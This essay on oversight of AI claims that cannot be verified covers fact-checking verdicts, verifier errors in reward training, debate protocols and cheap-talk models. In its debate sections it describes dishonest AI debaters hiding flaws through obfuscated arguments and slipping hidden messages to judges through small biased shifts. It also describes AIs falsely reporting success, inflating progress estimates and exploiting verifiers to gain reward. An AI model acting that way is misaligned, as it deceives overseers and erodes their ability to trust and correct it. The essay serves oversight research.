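# What overseers should do with AI claims they cannot verify

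## What makes a claim unverifiable, and what the overseer has to decide

A claim is unverifiable when the person relying on it cannot confirm or refute it with the evidence, skill, time and money available. Courts, editors and patients have always had to deal with such claims, but AI systems have enlarged the problem by writing research memos, encyclopedia articles, software and scientific arguments faster than people can check them. Someone who checks this work claim by claim will typically confirm many claims, catch some errors, and be left with some claims they cannot settle either way.

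Researchers disagree about what to do with claims that overseers cannot verify. Some hope to reduce their number by inventing better checks. Others would give these claims little or no weight, or have the AI say nothing where nobody can check it. Still others propose judging the claims by the AI's past accuracy, penalising them in training, or scoring them against what other sources report.

### Claims, checks and verdicts

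An overseer is the person, organisation or trusted program that judges an AI's output and decides whether to believe it, act on it or reward it. A claim is a statement about how things are, so it can be true or false. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), a method for scoring the accuracy of long AI-written texts, selects descriptions of a single event or state and sets aside advice, fiction and opinion. The paper calls the excluded material unverifiable too, but that material poses a different problem because there is no fact to check.

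A check compares a claim with evidence and returns one of three verdicts. The claim is supported if the evidence backs it, refuted if the evidence contradicts it, and undetermined if the evidence does neither. This scheme comes from research on automated fact-checking. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) used the labels Supported, Refuted and NotEnoughInfo for 185,445 claims made by altering Wikipedia sentences. Later systems use "inconclusive", "insufficient" or "unverified" for the third verdict.

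A claim that a checker cannot verify may still be true. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents write 1,440 memos about 30 companies from official company documents, then checked 77,272 claims against the same documents. Their checking program marked a claim refuted only when matching evidence directly contradicted it. One memo gave $89.11 as the average purchase at the retailer Home Depot in the last quarter of its 2024 financial year. The program found no matching figure and marked the claim unverified, but the figure was right and also appears in RetailWire's *Home Depot Reports Solid Fourth-Quarter Earnings and Positive 2025 Outlook* (2025). Across all the memos, the program marked 5,741 claims unverified and 1,063 refuted, so an overseer who read "unverified" as "wrong" would count more than six times as many errors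 as the evidence shows.

Reading "undetermined" as "probably fine" is equally unfounded. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model, an AI system that produces text, has to answer a question without one piece of information it needs. A separate program tries every permitted value of the missing piece. If different values lead to different correct answers, any definite answer from the model is unsupported. The model's answer is sometimes right by luck and sometimes wrong, but the visible information is the same either way.

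*ClaimCheck* (2025), a fact-checking system built on small language models, is instructed to count a claim as refuted, rather than unverified, if no credible source supports it. That rule has some merit when a true claim would almost certainly have left a trace. A thorough search that finds nothing does carry information, although biologists often repeat that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, shows that arguing for the absence of an effect takes statistical tools made for the purpose. *Missing data as data* gives a rule of thumb: if an event occurs in none of n reports, a 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/n. If none of 300 reports mentions a burglary, for example, the interval runs from 0 to 1%.

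Let p be the probability, before a search, that a claim is true, and d the probability that the search would find support if it were true. If false claims never turn up support, the probability that the claim is true after an empty search is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd). When p is 0.8, an empty search lowers the probability to about 0.17 if d is 0.95, but only to about 0.78 if d is 0.1. ClaimCheck's rule is therefore reasonable for a claim that a head of state died yesterday, but poor for one about a village schoolteacher in 1920.

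An AI's measured accuracy can depend on how an evaluator treats claims that are neither supported nor refuted. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. In a random sample of articles by OpenAI's gpt-5-mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% undetermined. The model's accuracy is about 98% if the evaluator drops the undetermined claims and 68% if they count as errors. The evidence does not show which figure is closer to the truth.

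### The same claim, a different overseer

Whether a claim can be verified depends on the sources the overseer can consult as well as on the claim itself. Saeed and Razniewski drew 433 subjects that Wikipedia omits, so an overseer with only Wikipedia would have had to mark every claim about them "undetermined". When they checked the same claims against 133 selected websites instead, they found usable evidence on 311 of the subjects, and it supported 57.6% of the claims.

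Whether an overseer can verify a claim also depends on their time and skill. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people five minutes to answer multiple-choice questions about stories of some 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Without help from an AI, one participant still answered 89% correctly, against 49% for the others, so this participant could have checked answers in five minutes that the others could not reliably judge. The researchers left that person out of the main results because they wanted overseers who lacked what the task required.

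Limited budgets for checking explain much of why overseers can't verify AI claims. The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that people could understand most individual AI actions if they spent long enough on them, but that an AI takes far too many actions for that. A reviewer can work through one proposed change to a program, including its tests and the steps that led to it, but nobody can do so for every change. Oversight therefore depends on the budget per action, which will always be a small fraction of what a project could spend on a single action if it had to. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) models checking mathematically as an audit that happens with some probability, covers a limited number of claims, and ends in pass, fail or inconclusive. An audit with a budget of zero counts as inconclusive, so some claims are undetermined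 simply because nobody looked at them.

### Why checks run out

The most common obstacle is probably that the evidence is missing or that someone else has it and won't share it. The LLMpedia articles show this on a large scale. The project started from one subject and followed links outward. Between the first step and the sixth, Wikipedia's coverage of the subjects fell from 100% to 51%, and the undetermined share of claims rose from 4% to 43%, while the refuted share never passed 2%. More money or better access often solves the problem of missing or withheld evidence.

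Neither helps with claims about the future. According to RetailWire, Home Depot expected in February 2025 that its total sales would grow by 2.8% that year. No search at the time could have shown whether they would, but anyone could check later. Forecasts can also appear in text that is supposed to describe the past. Luo and colleagues found memos that presented events after the reporting period as established facts. These claims risked being labeled "unverified" because no sentence in the filings contradicted them.

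Waiting doesn't help with a counterfactual claim either. "Sales would have fallen without the price cut" is about events that never happened. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) describes a program that checks claims about recorded runs of AI agents. The program approves exact accounts of what happened in the runs but blocks causal claims, such as that a policy has stable effects, when the records fit more than one explanation. A new experiment can sometimes supply the missing comparison, but usually not for a single past event.

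A claim can also be hard to verify because the argument for it is too long or difficult to follow, even when all the evidence is on the page. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI Claude, has published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude wrote over 11 days, largely by itself. Readers who can't follow the proof can still rely on it because it is written in Lean, a language in which a program checks each step. Most arguments are not written in a form that a program can check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the case for the safety of a very advanced AI may rest on reasoning that people cannot follow and no program can check.

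Sometimes the overseer understands a claim fully but has no agreed way to judge it. Bowkis and colleagues contrast crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, with fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, where reasonable experts may disagree. Asking more experts does not necessarily help, because most of them can be wrong, as nineteenth-century physicists were when they widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether.

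When an AI reports that it is uncertain, or that it is thinking about the ocean, the overseer cannot observe that inner state directly. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) sets two conditions for trusting such a report: it must be accurate, and it must have the right cause. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why accuracy alone is not enough. A model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" because it learned the phrase in training, without inspecting its own workings. The researchers therefore planted known concepts in a model's internal activity and tested whether it reported them. It sometimes did, but not consistently. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that asking a model to rate its state on a scale can disturb that state. Claims about inner states can therefore be partly checked, but only an overseer with access to the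 model's internals can make much progress.

### Scalable oversight and reward

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let an overseer judge the work of a more capable AI. Bowman and colleagues define it as the ability to provide reliable labels, reward signals or critiques even after AI systems pass human level. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that the method must stay reliable when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review. In debate, a well-known proposal, two AIs argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. All such methods try to help the overseer determine whether more claims are true or false, with a manageable amount of effort. But more checking does not always improve the overseer's judgment. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people who researched an AI's answers online became more confident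 in them even when the answers were wrong.

Reward is the number that training is designed to increase. The AI produces answers, a person or program scores them, and training adjusts the AI so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) writes the reward as R(y, y\*), where y is the AI's answer and y\* is a reference answer, and training looks for the version of the AI with the highest average reward. In mathematics, R can simply be 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that this method is attractive because the scorer only has to check the final answer, not the steps that led to it. Often, though, a check can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. For example, a program that passes its tests may still be faulty in ways the tests do not cover. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026)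 calls this one-sided verifiability. If a scorer gives high scores to wrong answers that it fails to catch, reward can rise while correctness falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out the conditions under which this happens.

### Believing, acting and rewarding

An overseer with an undetermined claim has to decide how probable it is, whether to act on it, and what reward it should earn in training. Writers on the subject often confuse these decisions. Whether to act depends on the stakes as well as the probability, and the reward depends on what the AI will do next time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that much research on scalable oversight aims to produce training signals, whereas the overseer of an AI already in use is often a person deciding whether to accept one answer. The model in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* rejects a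 proposal when an audit with no budget is inconclusive. That may be a sound rule for action, but the rejection is not evidence that the proposal is bad.

Suppose an AI gives its overseer a report of 100 claims. Checking finds 60 supported, 10 refuted and 30 undetermined, and every verdict of supported or refuted is correct. The overseer can conclude only that between 60 and 90 of the claims are true. In fact, 18 of the 30 undetermined claims are true and 12 are false. The AI's confidence is 0.9 on 15 of them and 0.3 on the other 15, which gives an expected total of 13.5 + 4.5 = 18 true claims, matching the actual number. But the overseer never learns these confidence levels, so they can't help narrow the range.

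Now let acting on a true claim gain 1, acting on a false one lose 3, and leaving a claim alone bring 0. If a claim is true with probability p, acting on it yields on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3.

This is above zero only if p is greater than 3/4, the break-even probability. In general, with a gain of G and a loss of L, the break-even probability is L/(G + L). Acting on all 30 undetermined claims yields 18 − 36 = −18, and ignoring all 30 yields 0. An overseer who could tell which claims were true would act only on those and gain 18.

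A claim picked at random from the 30 has a probability of 0.6, so the overseer would be right to think it more likely true than not, but also right not to act on it. If acting on a false claim lost only 0.5, the break-even probability would fall to 1/3 and acting on all 30 would yield 18 − 6 = 12, even though the claims would be no more credible. At the original loss, a conclusive check is worth 0.6 per claim on average, because it lets the overseer act if the claim is true and hold back if it is false. A check is therefore worth making if the effort it takes is valued at less than 0.6.

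The overseer must decide separately how to reward claims. If training gives 1 point for every claim that isn't refuted, the report gets 90, including 12 for false claims that the overseer could not catch. Training will then make such claims more frequent. If training rewards only supported claims, the report gets 60, and the AI gets no more for the 18 true but undetermined claims than if it had left them out. The overseer may badly want to hear some of those claims. For example, an engineer who gets an unconfirmed warning about a crack in a bridge may put its probability at 0.3 and decide not to close the bridge, but still want to get the next such warning.

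## What debate and similar methods leave unresolved

If the overseer in the last example could check the 30 undetermined claims, nobody would need a rule for guessing about them. Much research on scalable oversight therefore starts by having the AI put its claims in a form that a person or program can test, and accepting only those that pass. Accepting a claim because it passed a good check requires much less trust in the AI than relying on evidence such as its past accuracy or stated confidence, which a deceptive AI could fake.

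The case for debate is even stronger in training. As Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, if a capable opponent will probably expose a false claim, the AI does better not to make it. The benefit therefore extends to claims that nobody ends up checking. All this assumes that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one, which is often true. For example, a reader who would never have found the error in a set of accounts can usually see it once somebody points to the line.

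### How a debate narrows a large claim

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AIs in 2018. One AI makes a large claim and splits it into smaller ones that together support it. Its opponent picks the weakest, and the first AI defends that one by splitting it again. This repeats until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle directly. Whoever is right on that point wins the debate and gets the reward.

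*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. An AI has written a long, complicated change to a program and claims that it works. The opponent objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI defends the value by tracing the function step by step. The opponent disputes a single step, which calls a library (ready-made code that the program uses). The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the live system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge then only has to look up a version number and doesn't need to read the whole change.

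Debate can greatly reduce the judge's work. If every claim splits into 10 smaller ones and the debate goes three levels down, the full argument has 1,000 points at the bottom, and the judge rules on only one of them. But this works only if the opponent knows where to look. An opponent who can recognise the faulty branch at each level reaches the flaw in three choices, while one who guesses has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it.

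### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that debates could fail because of what is called the obfuscated-arguments problem. In its experiments, people debated physics questions before human judges, and a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong but could not say which step was wrong.

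For example, take a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors would take impractically long. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and claims that each interval contains none. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither knows which. Each time the opponent picks an interval, the dishonest debater divides it again, and the debate almost always ends at a small interval that contains no factor.

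Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why a proof about the fast test is easier to examine than a search through all possible factors. They worried more about the physics arguments. To build one, a debater starts with the answer they are defending and picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts the subclaim, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. Eventually the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

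Judges can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones are long too. Two honest arguments about physics had each reached around 30 steps when less than half was written out. If an argument needs 30 steps and each is independently right with probability 0.99, the whole argument holds with probability 0.74. At 0.96 per step, that probability is 0.29. A judge would have to distinguish 99% from 96% confidence on single steps, and Barnes and Christiano thought it probably unreasonable to expect 99% confidence from a judge. Spot checks don't separate honest from dishonest arguments well either, because every step in the honest argument is right and so is nearly every step in the dishonest one.

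They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find any flaw in it. The argument must therefore be short, or its conclusion must hold unless many of its steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified this way. Long experience may give an expert good reason to be 90% confident, but the expert may not be able to turn that experience into steps a layperson could check.

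One way to prevent obfuscation is to make the debaters write out the complete argument in terms the judge can follow. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras developed a version of this in 2024. This approach saves much less work, because in the software example the first AI would have to document how and why every piece of the program works.

### Attaching probabilities to subclaims

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to estimate each one's probability. The prover then chooses a subclaim whose estimate it considers wrong, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and defends that subclaim in the next round. The prover earns points if the estimates in successive rounds are inconsistent in the direction it predicted.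 In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimate.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into 10 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. The prover will most likely choose a true subclaim, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. Since the prover's points depend on the size of the errors it can identify, hiding the flaw earns it almost no points.

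An honest prover can win if it knows the answers to its own subclaims and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts do not add up to a large doubt about the whole. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the original definition, which had caused an error in the main theorem.

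If two thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective, a quarter of those favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most studies favour the drug. Errors with a probability of 1/4 per favourable study can therefore overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies are favourable, one error is enough. A 1/50 chance of error in each favourable study can then overturn the claim for certain, if exactly one of them is always wrong, so ρ is 50. For a proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000.

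The estimator can defeat a fragile argument by doubting every part a little, even if the argument is sound, so the method may reject true claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, since an honest estimator can still win on average against a dishonest prover when arguments are fragile. They suggest that debaters might supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims, which tend to be fragile, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

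Their guarantee holds only on average over many questions. It shows that training can reward the prover for answering nearly all of them correctly, but it doesn't certify any single answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for each question under the same stability condition. In this version, the opponent can win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise it picks a subclaim at random, with odds calculated from the structure of the argument. If the original claim is false, a debate of d levels exposes a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With 99 studies at each of three levels and ρ equal to 4, that minimum is 1 in 64, while a blind search for a single flaw would have a 1 in 970,299 chance of finding it. Two hundred independent debates would expose the falsehood about 96% of the time.

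Li and colleagues also prove that, up to a constant factor, no method can do better if it can use human judgment only by asking for rulings and receiving answers. Fragile arguments therefore take a lot of work to check under any protocol of this kind. Reducing that work would require knowing something about how the human rulings are related.

Debate also needs an opponent that argues for the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) objects that oversight matters most when no AI can be trusted to do so. Its alternative uses a single AI and repeatedly restores it to a saved state, so the AI cannot adjust its answers to what the overseer asked in other runs. In a small test built around an image classifier, the overseer consulted the classifier a median of about 76 times, while the largest computation would have needed about 67 million consultations.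 But the method again requires robustness, meaning that the result must stay the same if a small share of the answers it rests on change. It also fails if the AI can keep notes somewhere that the overseer doesn't reset.

### Accepting an answer only on passed checks

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a protocol for a person who has one AI's answer and no second AI to argue against it. The AI's explanations can guide the person's questions, but only passed checks count towards accepting the answer. Each check needs a known upper limit, q, on the probability that a false claim would pass it.

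The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q after every pass. They accept the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest tolerable probability of accepting a false claim. They reject it after a single failure, or if the rounds run out first. The paper proves that the probability of accepting a false claim is then at most δ, whatever the AI says.

For example, a person can check a claimed product of two large matrices (tables of numbers) without redoing the multiplication. They apply both the original matrices and the claimed product to a random list of numbers and compare the results. A wrong product passes this test with probability at most q = 1/2. For δ = 0.05 the score must reach 20, and five passes bring it to 32. But people make mistakes, and if they carry out a check correctly with probability c, the limit on the probability of a false pass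 rises to 1 − c(1 − q). With c at 0.9 the limit is 0.55, and five passes fall just short of the required score, so the person needs a sixth.

More checks also create more chances for a true claim to be rejected because a person made a mistake. The paper compares five short matrix checks with one full multiplication, using assumed rates of human error. The short checks accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% for the full multiplication, but their guaranteed rate of accepting a correct product is lower, at 91% rather than 94%.

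The paper's other example, a conference schedule, is less encouraging. The AI claims that the schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks one requirement at random, such as that a certain speaker's two sessions don't overlap. If 1 of 100 requirements fails, a random check has a 99% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to δ = 0.05 takes 299 random draws, while checking every requirement once takes only 100 checks. Random checks of separate points save work only if a false claim would fail in many places. The matrix test avoids this problem because a single wrong entry can affect the whole comparison.

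An overseer could also mistake δ for a limit on the share of accepted claims that are false. δ limits how often false claims pass, but that share also depends on what the AI submits. Suppose an AI submits 1,000 claims, of which 900 are false. At δ = 0.05, up to 45 false claims may pass. If 45 do, and 91 of the 100 true claims also pass, about a third of the accepted claims are false.

The harder problem in practice is finding the limit q. For a matrix product or a schedule, q follows from the structure of the task. Nobody has a figure for q for a claim like "profits fell because of freight costs". Asking another AI to check the claim doesn't provide one, because a checker that is accurate on average may still have weaknesses that the first AI can exploit. When the researchers had one language model question another on difficult exam questions, answers accepted without revision were more accurate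 than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

### Experiments with verified quotes

Earlier debate experiments used the much simpler check of whether a quotation appeared in a text. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to argue about science fiction stories. Two debaters read a story and defended opposite answers to a question about it. The judge, who had not read the story, saw only their arguments and short quotes that the software highlighted as word-for-word. In each round the two debaters together could reveal about 1.8% of an average story. The judge gave a probability for each answer and scored higher for putting more on the right one, minus a small penalty for every extra round.

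Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after debates. Accuracy was 74% in consultancy, where the judge questioned a single expert who had been assigned the wrong answer half the time. Debates were also about a third shorter. In 46% of the mistakes after debates, the honest debater had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence. In consultancies, 52% of the mistakes arose because the expert obscured the relevant evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, however, debate did no better than consultancy.

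*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the design with stronger AI debaters. A program marked each quote "verified" if it matched the story exactly and "unverified" if it didn't, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotes. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. AI judges were right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time. AI judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were.

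These results support the idea that opposition helps, but the judge could conclude very little from whether a quote was marked as verified. A verified quote could still be ironic or be retracted in the next sentence of the story, and an unverified one might be an invention or a fair paraphrase. The judge had to work out what the verified quotes meant and do without the unverified ones.

The hidden story also made the task unusual, since a text that would settle the question existed and the researchers withheld it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that most of the positive findings on debate depend on this artificial handicap. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, criticise the use of judges' accuracy as the measure of success, because a judge who believed everything a mostly truthful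 AI said would score very well while providing no oversight. They instead measure how much more an AI gains by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. Debate scored best on this measure too, in a test on 100 school mathematics problems, though they warn that such results may hold only where the right answers are known.

Later experiments moved away from hidden texts. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, and must decide whether the answer is right. The paper also cites a study of four oversight games, including debate, in which success rates fell as the supervised system grew stronger. Results also depend on the quality of the judge. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%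 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, although the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Human judges have weaknesses too, including a tendency to confirm what they already believe.

### True evidence that misleads

A judge can verify every quotation and still be misled by which ones were selected. In Barnes and Christiano's debates, a dishonest debater would make several correct claims that together suggested something false, and the honest debater could challenge only one claim at a time. They then let either side pursue the question of which answer looks better given everything in the round, so the honest debater could challenge the misleading implication directly.

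That remedy works if the implication bears on the question under debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* considers implications that don't. In its example, a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, one debater also secretly wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Suppose the bridge has 20 real defects, any five of which would prove it unsafe. By presenting the five rustiest, the debater wins with true evidence and leaves the judge with a belief about the cause that nobody has examined.

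The paper proves a related result for debates in which one AI reports a probability in each of T rounds. The AI shifts every report by a small amount Δ, in a direction that depends on the hidden message. If Δ is small enough, an honest opponent is unlikely to object and the chance of a correct verdict hardly changes. But the information the judge could extract about the hidden question grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it approaches the full message. The AI can therefore halve its shifts and make up for it with four times as many rounds.

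The proof measures how much information gets through. It doesn't show that judges come to believe anything false, and the verdict on the bridge's safety is still correct. The risk is to the other conclusions the overseer draws from the debate, such as whom to blame or which contractor to hire. Checking for a consistent bias across many rounds can expose smaller shifts than checking each round separately, but it is more work for the overseer.

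### What each method leaves undetermined

In ordinary debate, the judge examines only the point that the opponent chooses to challenge. If an argument rests on 1,000 small points, 999 go unchecked, and the judge has to assume that the opponent would have challenged any that were false. If the opponent insists that there is a flaw somewhere but can't find it, the judge still can't tell whether the original claim is true.

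Prover-estimator debate rejects the claim in many of these cases, and some of the rejected claims will be true. These true claims include those whose only known arguments are fragile and those the AI got right without being able to answer the subclaims beneath them. Li and colleagues' version has the same problem with fragile arguments. The passed-check protocol also rejects true claims when the rounds run out, and it does not help where no check has a known limit on false passes or where the claim has no definite truth value. Verified quotes confirm a source's wording, but not what the passage means or what the debater left out.

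These methods all work best on arguments that are too long or difficult for the overseer to follow, but they can't supply evidence that nobody has. A debate about next year's sales eventually narrows to smaller claims about next year, which the judge can't settle today. Where experts have no agreed way to judge a claim, the debate ends with someone's opinion, which the theory treats as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems they have not solved.

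An overseer who accepts only claims that survive debate or a similar method should record why they rejected each of the others. Otherwise, someone may later assume that a claim failed a check when the budget had run out or the argument for the claim was fragile.

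## Discounting claims that come without checkable support

The simplest policy for claims that remain undetermined after checking is to give them less weight than verified ones. Full discounting gives a claim no weight, so the overseer believes what they would have believed if the AI had never made it. Partial discounting lets the claim change the overseer's belief, but less than a verified claim would.

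Giving a claim no weight is different from treating it as false. If an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that a bridge has a crack and gives no weight to an AI's warning, the estimate stays at 5%. Lowering it to 0 would count the warning as evidence that the bridge is sound, which would need a separate justification.

The main advantage of discounting unsupported claims is that the AI has to find the evidence, which it can usually do with less effort than a person can. An AI can write a hundred claims in the time a person needs to check one, so if overseers believed unsupported claims, it could win trust just by writing more of them. Discounting those claims means the AI has to supply sources, calculations or tests to be believed, however confident it sounds.

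Philosophers have long debated a similar rule for human speakers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable, and that those reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony. On this view, an AI's assurance that it is reliable would not be such a reason. But an overseer who had good reasons to trust the AI could accept a claim without separate evidence for it, so reductionism supports a weaker rule than fully discounting claims that come without checkable support.

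### How far an assertion should move belief

Bayes' rule gives the weight that an assertion deserves. If H is the claim and A is the event that the AI asserts it, then

P(H | A) / P(not H | A) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(A | H) / P(A | not H).

The left side is the odds that the claim is true after the AI has made it, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before. The last fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is the chance that the AI would make the claim if it were true, divided by the chance if it were false. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal neutral if it leaves every belief unchanged, and shows that this happens only if the signal is equally likely whatever the truth is. So full discounting is right when the AI would make the claim whether or not it were true.

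| Probability before the assertion | After, ratio 1 | After, ratio 2 | After, ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 53% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 9% |

Suppose an AI makes a claim only if it is true when it knows the answer, and makes it whether or not it is true when it doesn't know. The ratio is then 1 if the AI never knows, 2 if it knows half the time, and 10 if it knows nine times out of ten.

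*Knowledge through social networks* describes the option of assuming that a source the hearer knows nothing about is right with a probability of about 0.66. The source is then about 1.9 times as likely to be right as wrong, so the hearer only partly discounts its claims. The justification is that people wouldn't bother to communicate if others weren't right more often than wrong. This reasoning is less convincing for an AI whose training may have rewarded false claims that nobody caught.

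Different claims from the same AI can have different ratios. Suppose a programming AI always reports success when it succeeds, but also reports success 80% of the time when it fails. Its reports of success have a ratio of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and deserve very little weight. Its reports of failure are conclusive, because it never makes one after succeeding. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* allows for this. It describes how people update their beliefs after hearing from a source, with the change depending on the direction and strength of the source's bias and on its expertise.

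AIs usually offer reasons along with their conclusions. Hahn, Harris and Corner note in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that traditional approaches to evaluating arguments ignore the reliability of the source, while the Bayesian approach can take it into account. An overseer who can follow part of an argument should give that part weight in its own right, even if they have to discount the rest.

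The overseer rarely knows the likelihood ratio. Estimating it from the AI's past claims has its own problems, and asking the same AI ten times doesn't give ten independent pieces of evidence, because all the answers may share an error.

### When the AI's goals differ from the overseer's

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies what such statements can convey when speaker and listener want different things. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the speaker reveals only a range that contains the truth. Under further assumptions, the listener does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

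For example, suppose an AI knows what percentage of a software project is finished, and every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely beforehand. The overseer wants an accurate estimate, but training has made the AI prefer an estimate 10 points too high. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the estimate and the figure it prefers. The overseer can't trust exact reports. If the overseer took them at face value, the AI would add 10 points, and if the overseer subtracted 10, the AI would add 20.

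A vaguer report can still be credible. Suppose the AI reports only whether the project is less or more than 30% finished, and the overseer estimates 15% if the answer is less and 65% if it is more. If the true figure is exactly 30%, the AI wants an estimate of 40%, which is equally far from both. Below 30% it prefers the lower estimate and above 30% the higher one, so it never gains by lying.

If the AI's and the overseer's preferred estimates differ by 1 point, the AI could credibly distinguish up to seven ranges. With a gap of 5 points, it could distinguish three, and with a gap of 25 points or more, the overseer should believe nothing the AI says. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible when both sides want the same thing, and talk is worthless when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

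Cheap-talk models imply that a listener should, in most cases, partially discount a speaker's claims, and discount them more when the conflict of interest is larger. These models are hard to apply to an AI because the overseer usually doesn't know what the AI's training has led it to pursue, let alone how far that is from what the overseer wants.

Full discounting can also be self-fulfilling. If the overseer ignores every unverifiable claim, the AI has no incentive to make such claims informative, and then the overseer is right to ignore them. This outcome is always possible in cheap-talk models, even when both sides want the same thing.

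The prospect of a discount can also improve what an expert chooses to learn. Deimen and Szalay (2017) compare taking advice from a biased expert with letting the expert decide. Experts who will make the decision themselves learn which action is best for them. An expert who only advises expects the decision-maker to discount advice based on that information, and so in some cases gathers information that is equally useful to both. Taking advice then works better than handing over the decision.

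### Support that the AI could have given

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. In these models, missing evidence can count heavily against a claim.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may state it exactly, vaguely or not at all, but may not lie. If the seller promises on the label that there are at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the label gives no number, they should conclude that the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller does best to reveal the exact number.

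In Grossman's model, buyers can verify a seller's statements at no cost after the sale, so an honest seller loses nothing by guaranteeing them. Buyers would assume that a seller who refused to guarantee a statement was lying, and would disregard the statement. This full discounting makes sense because the seller could so easily have supported the statement.

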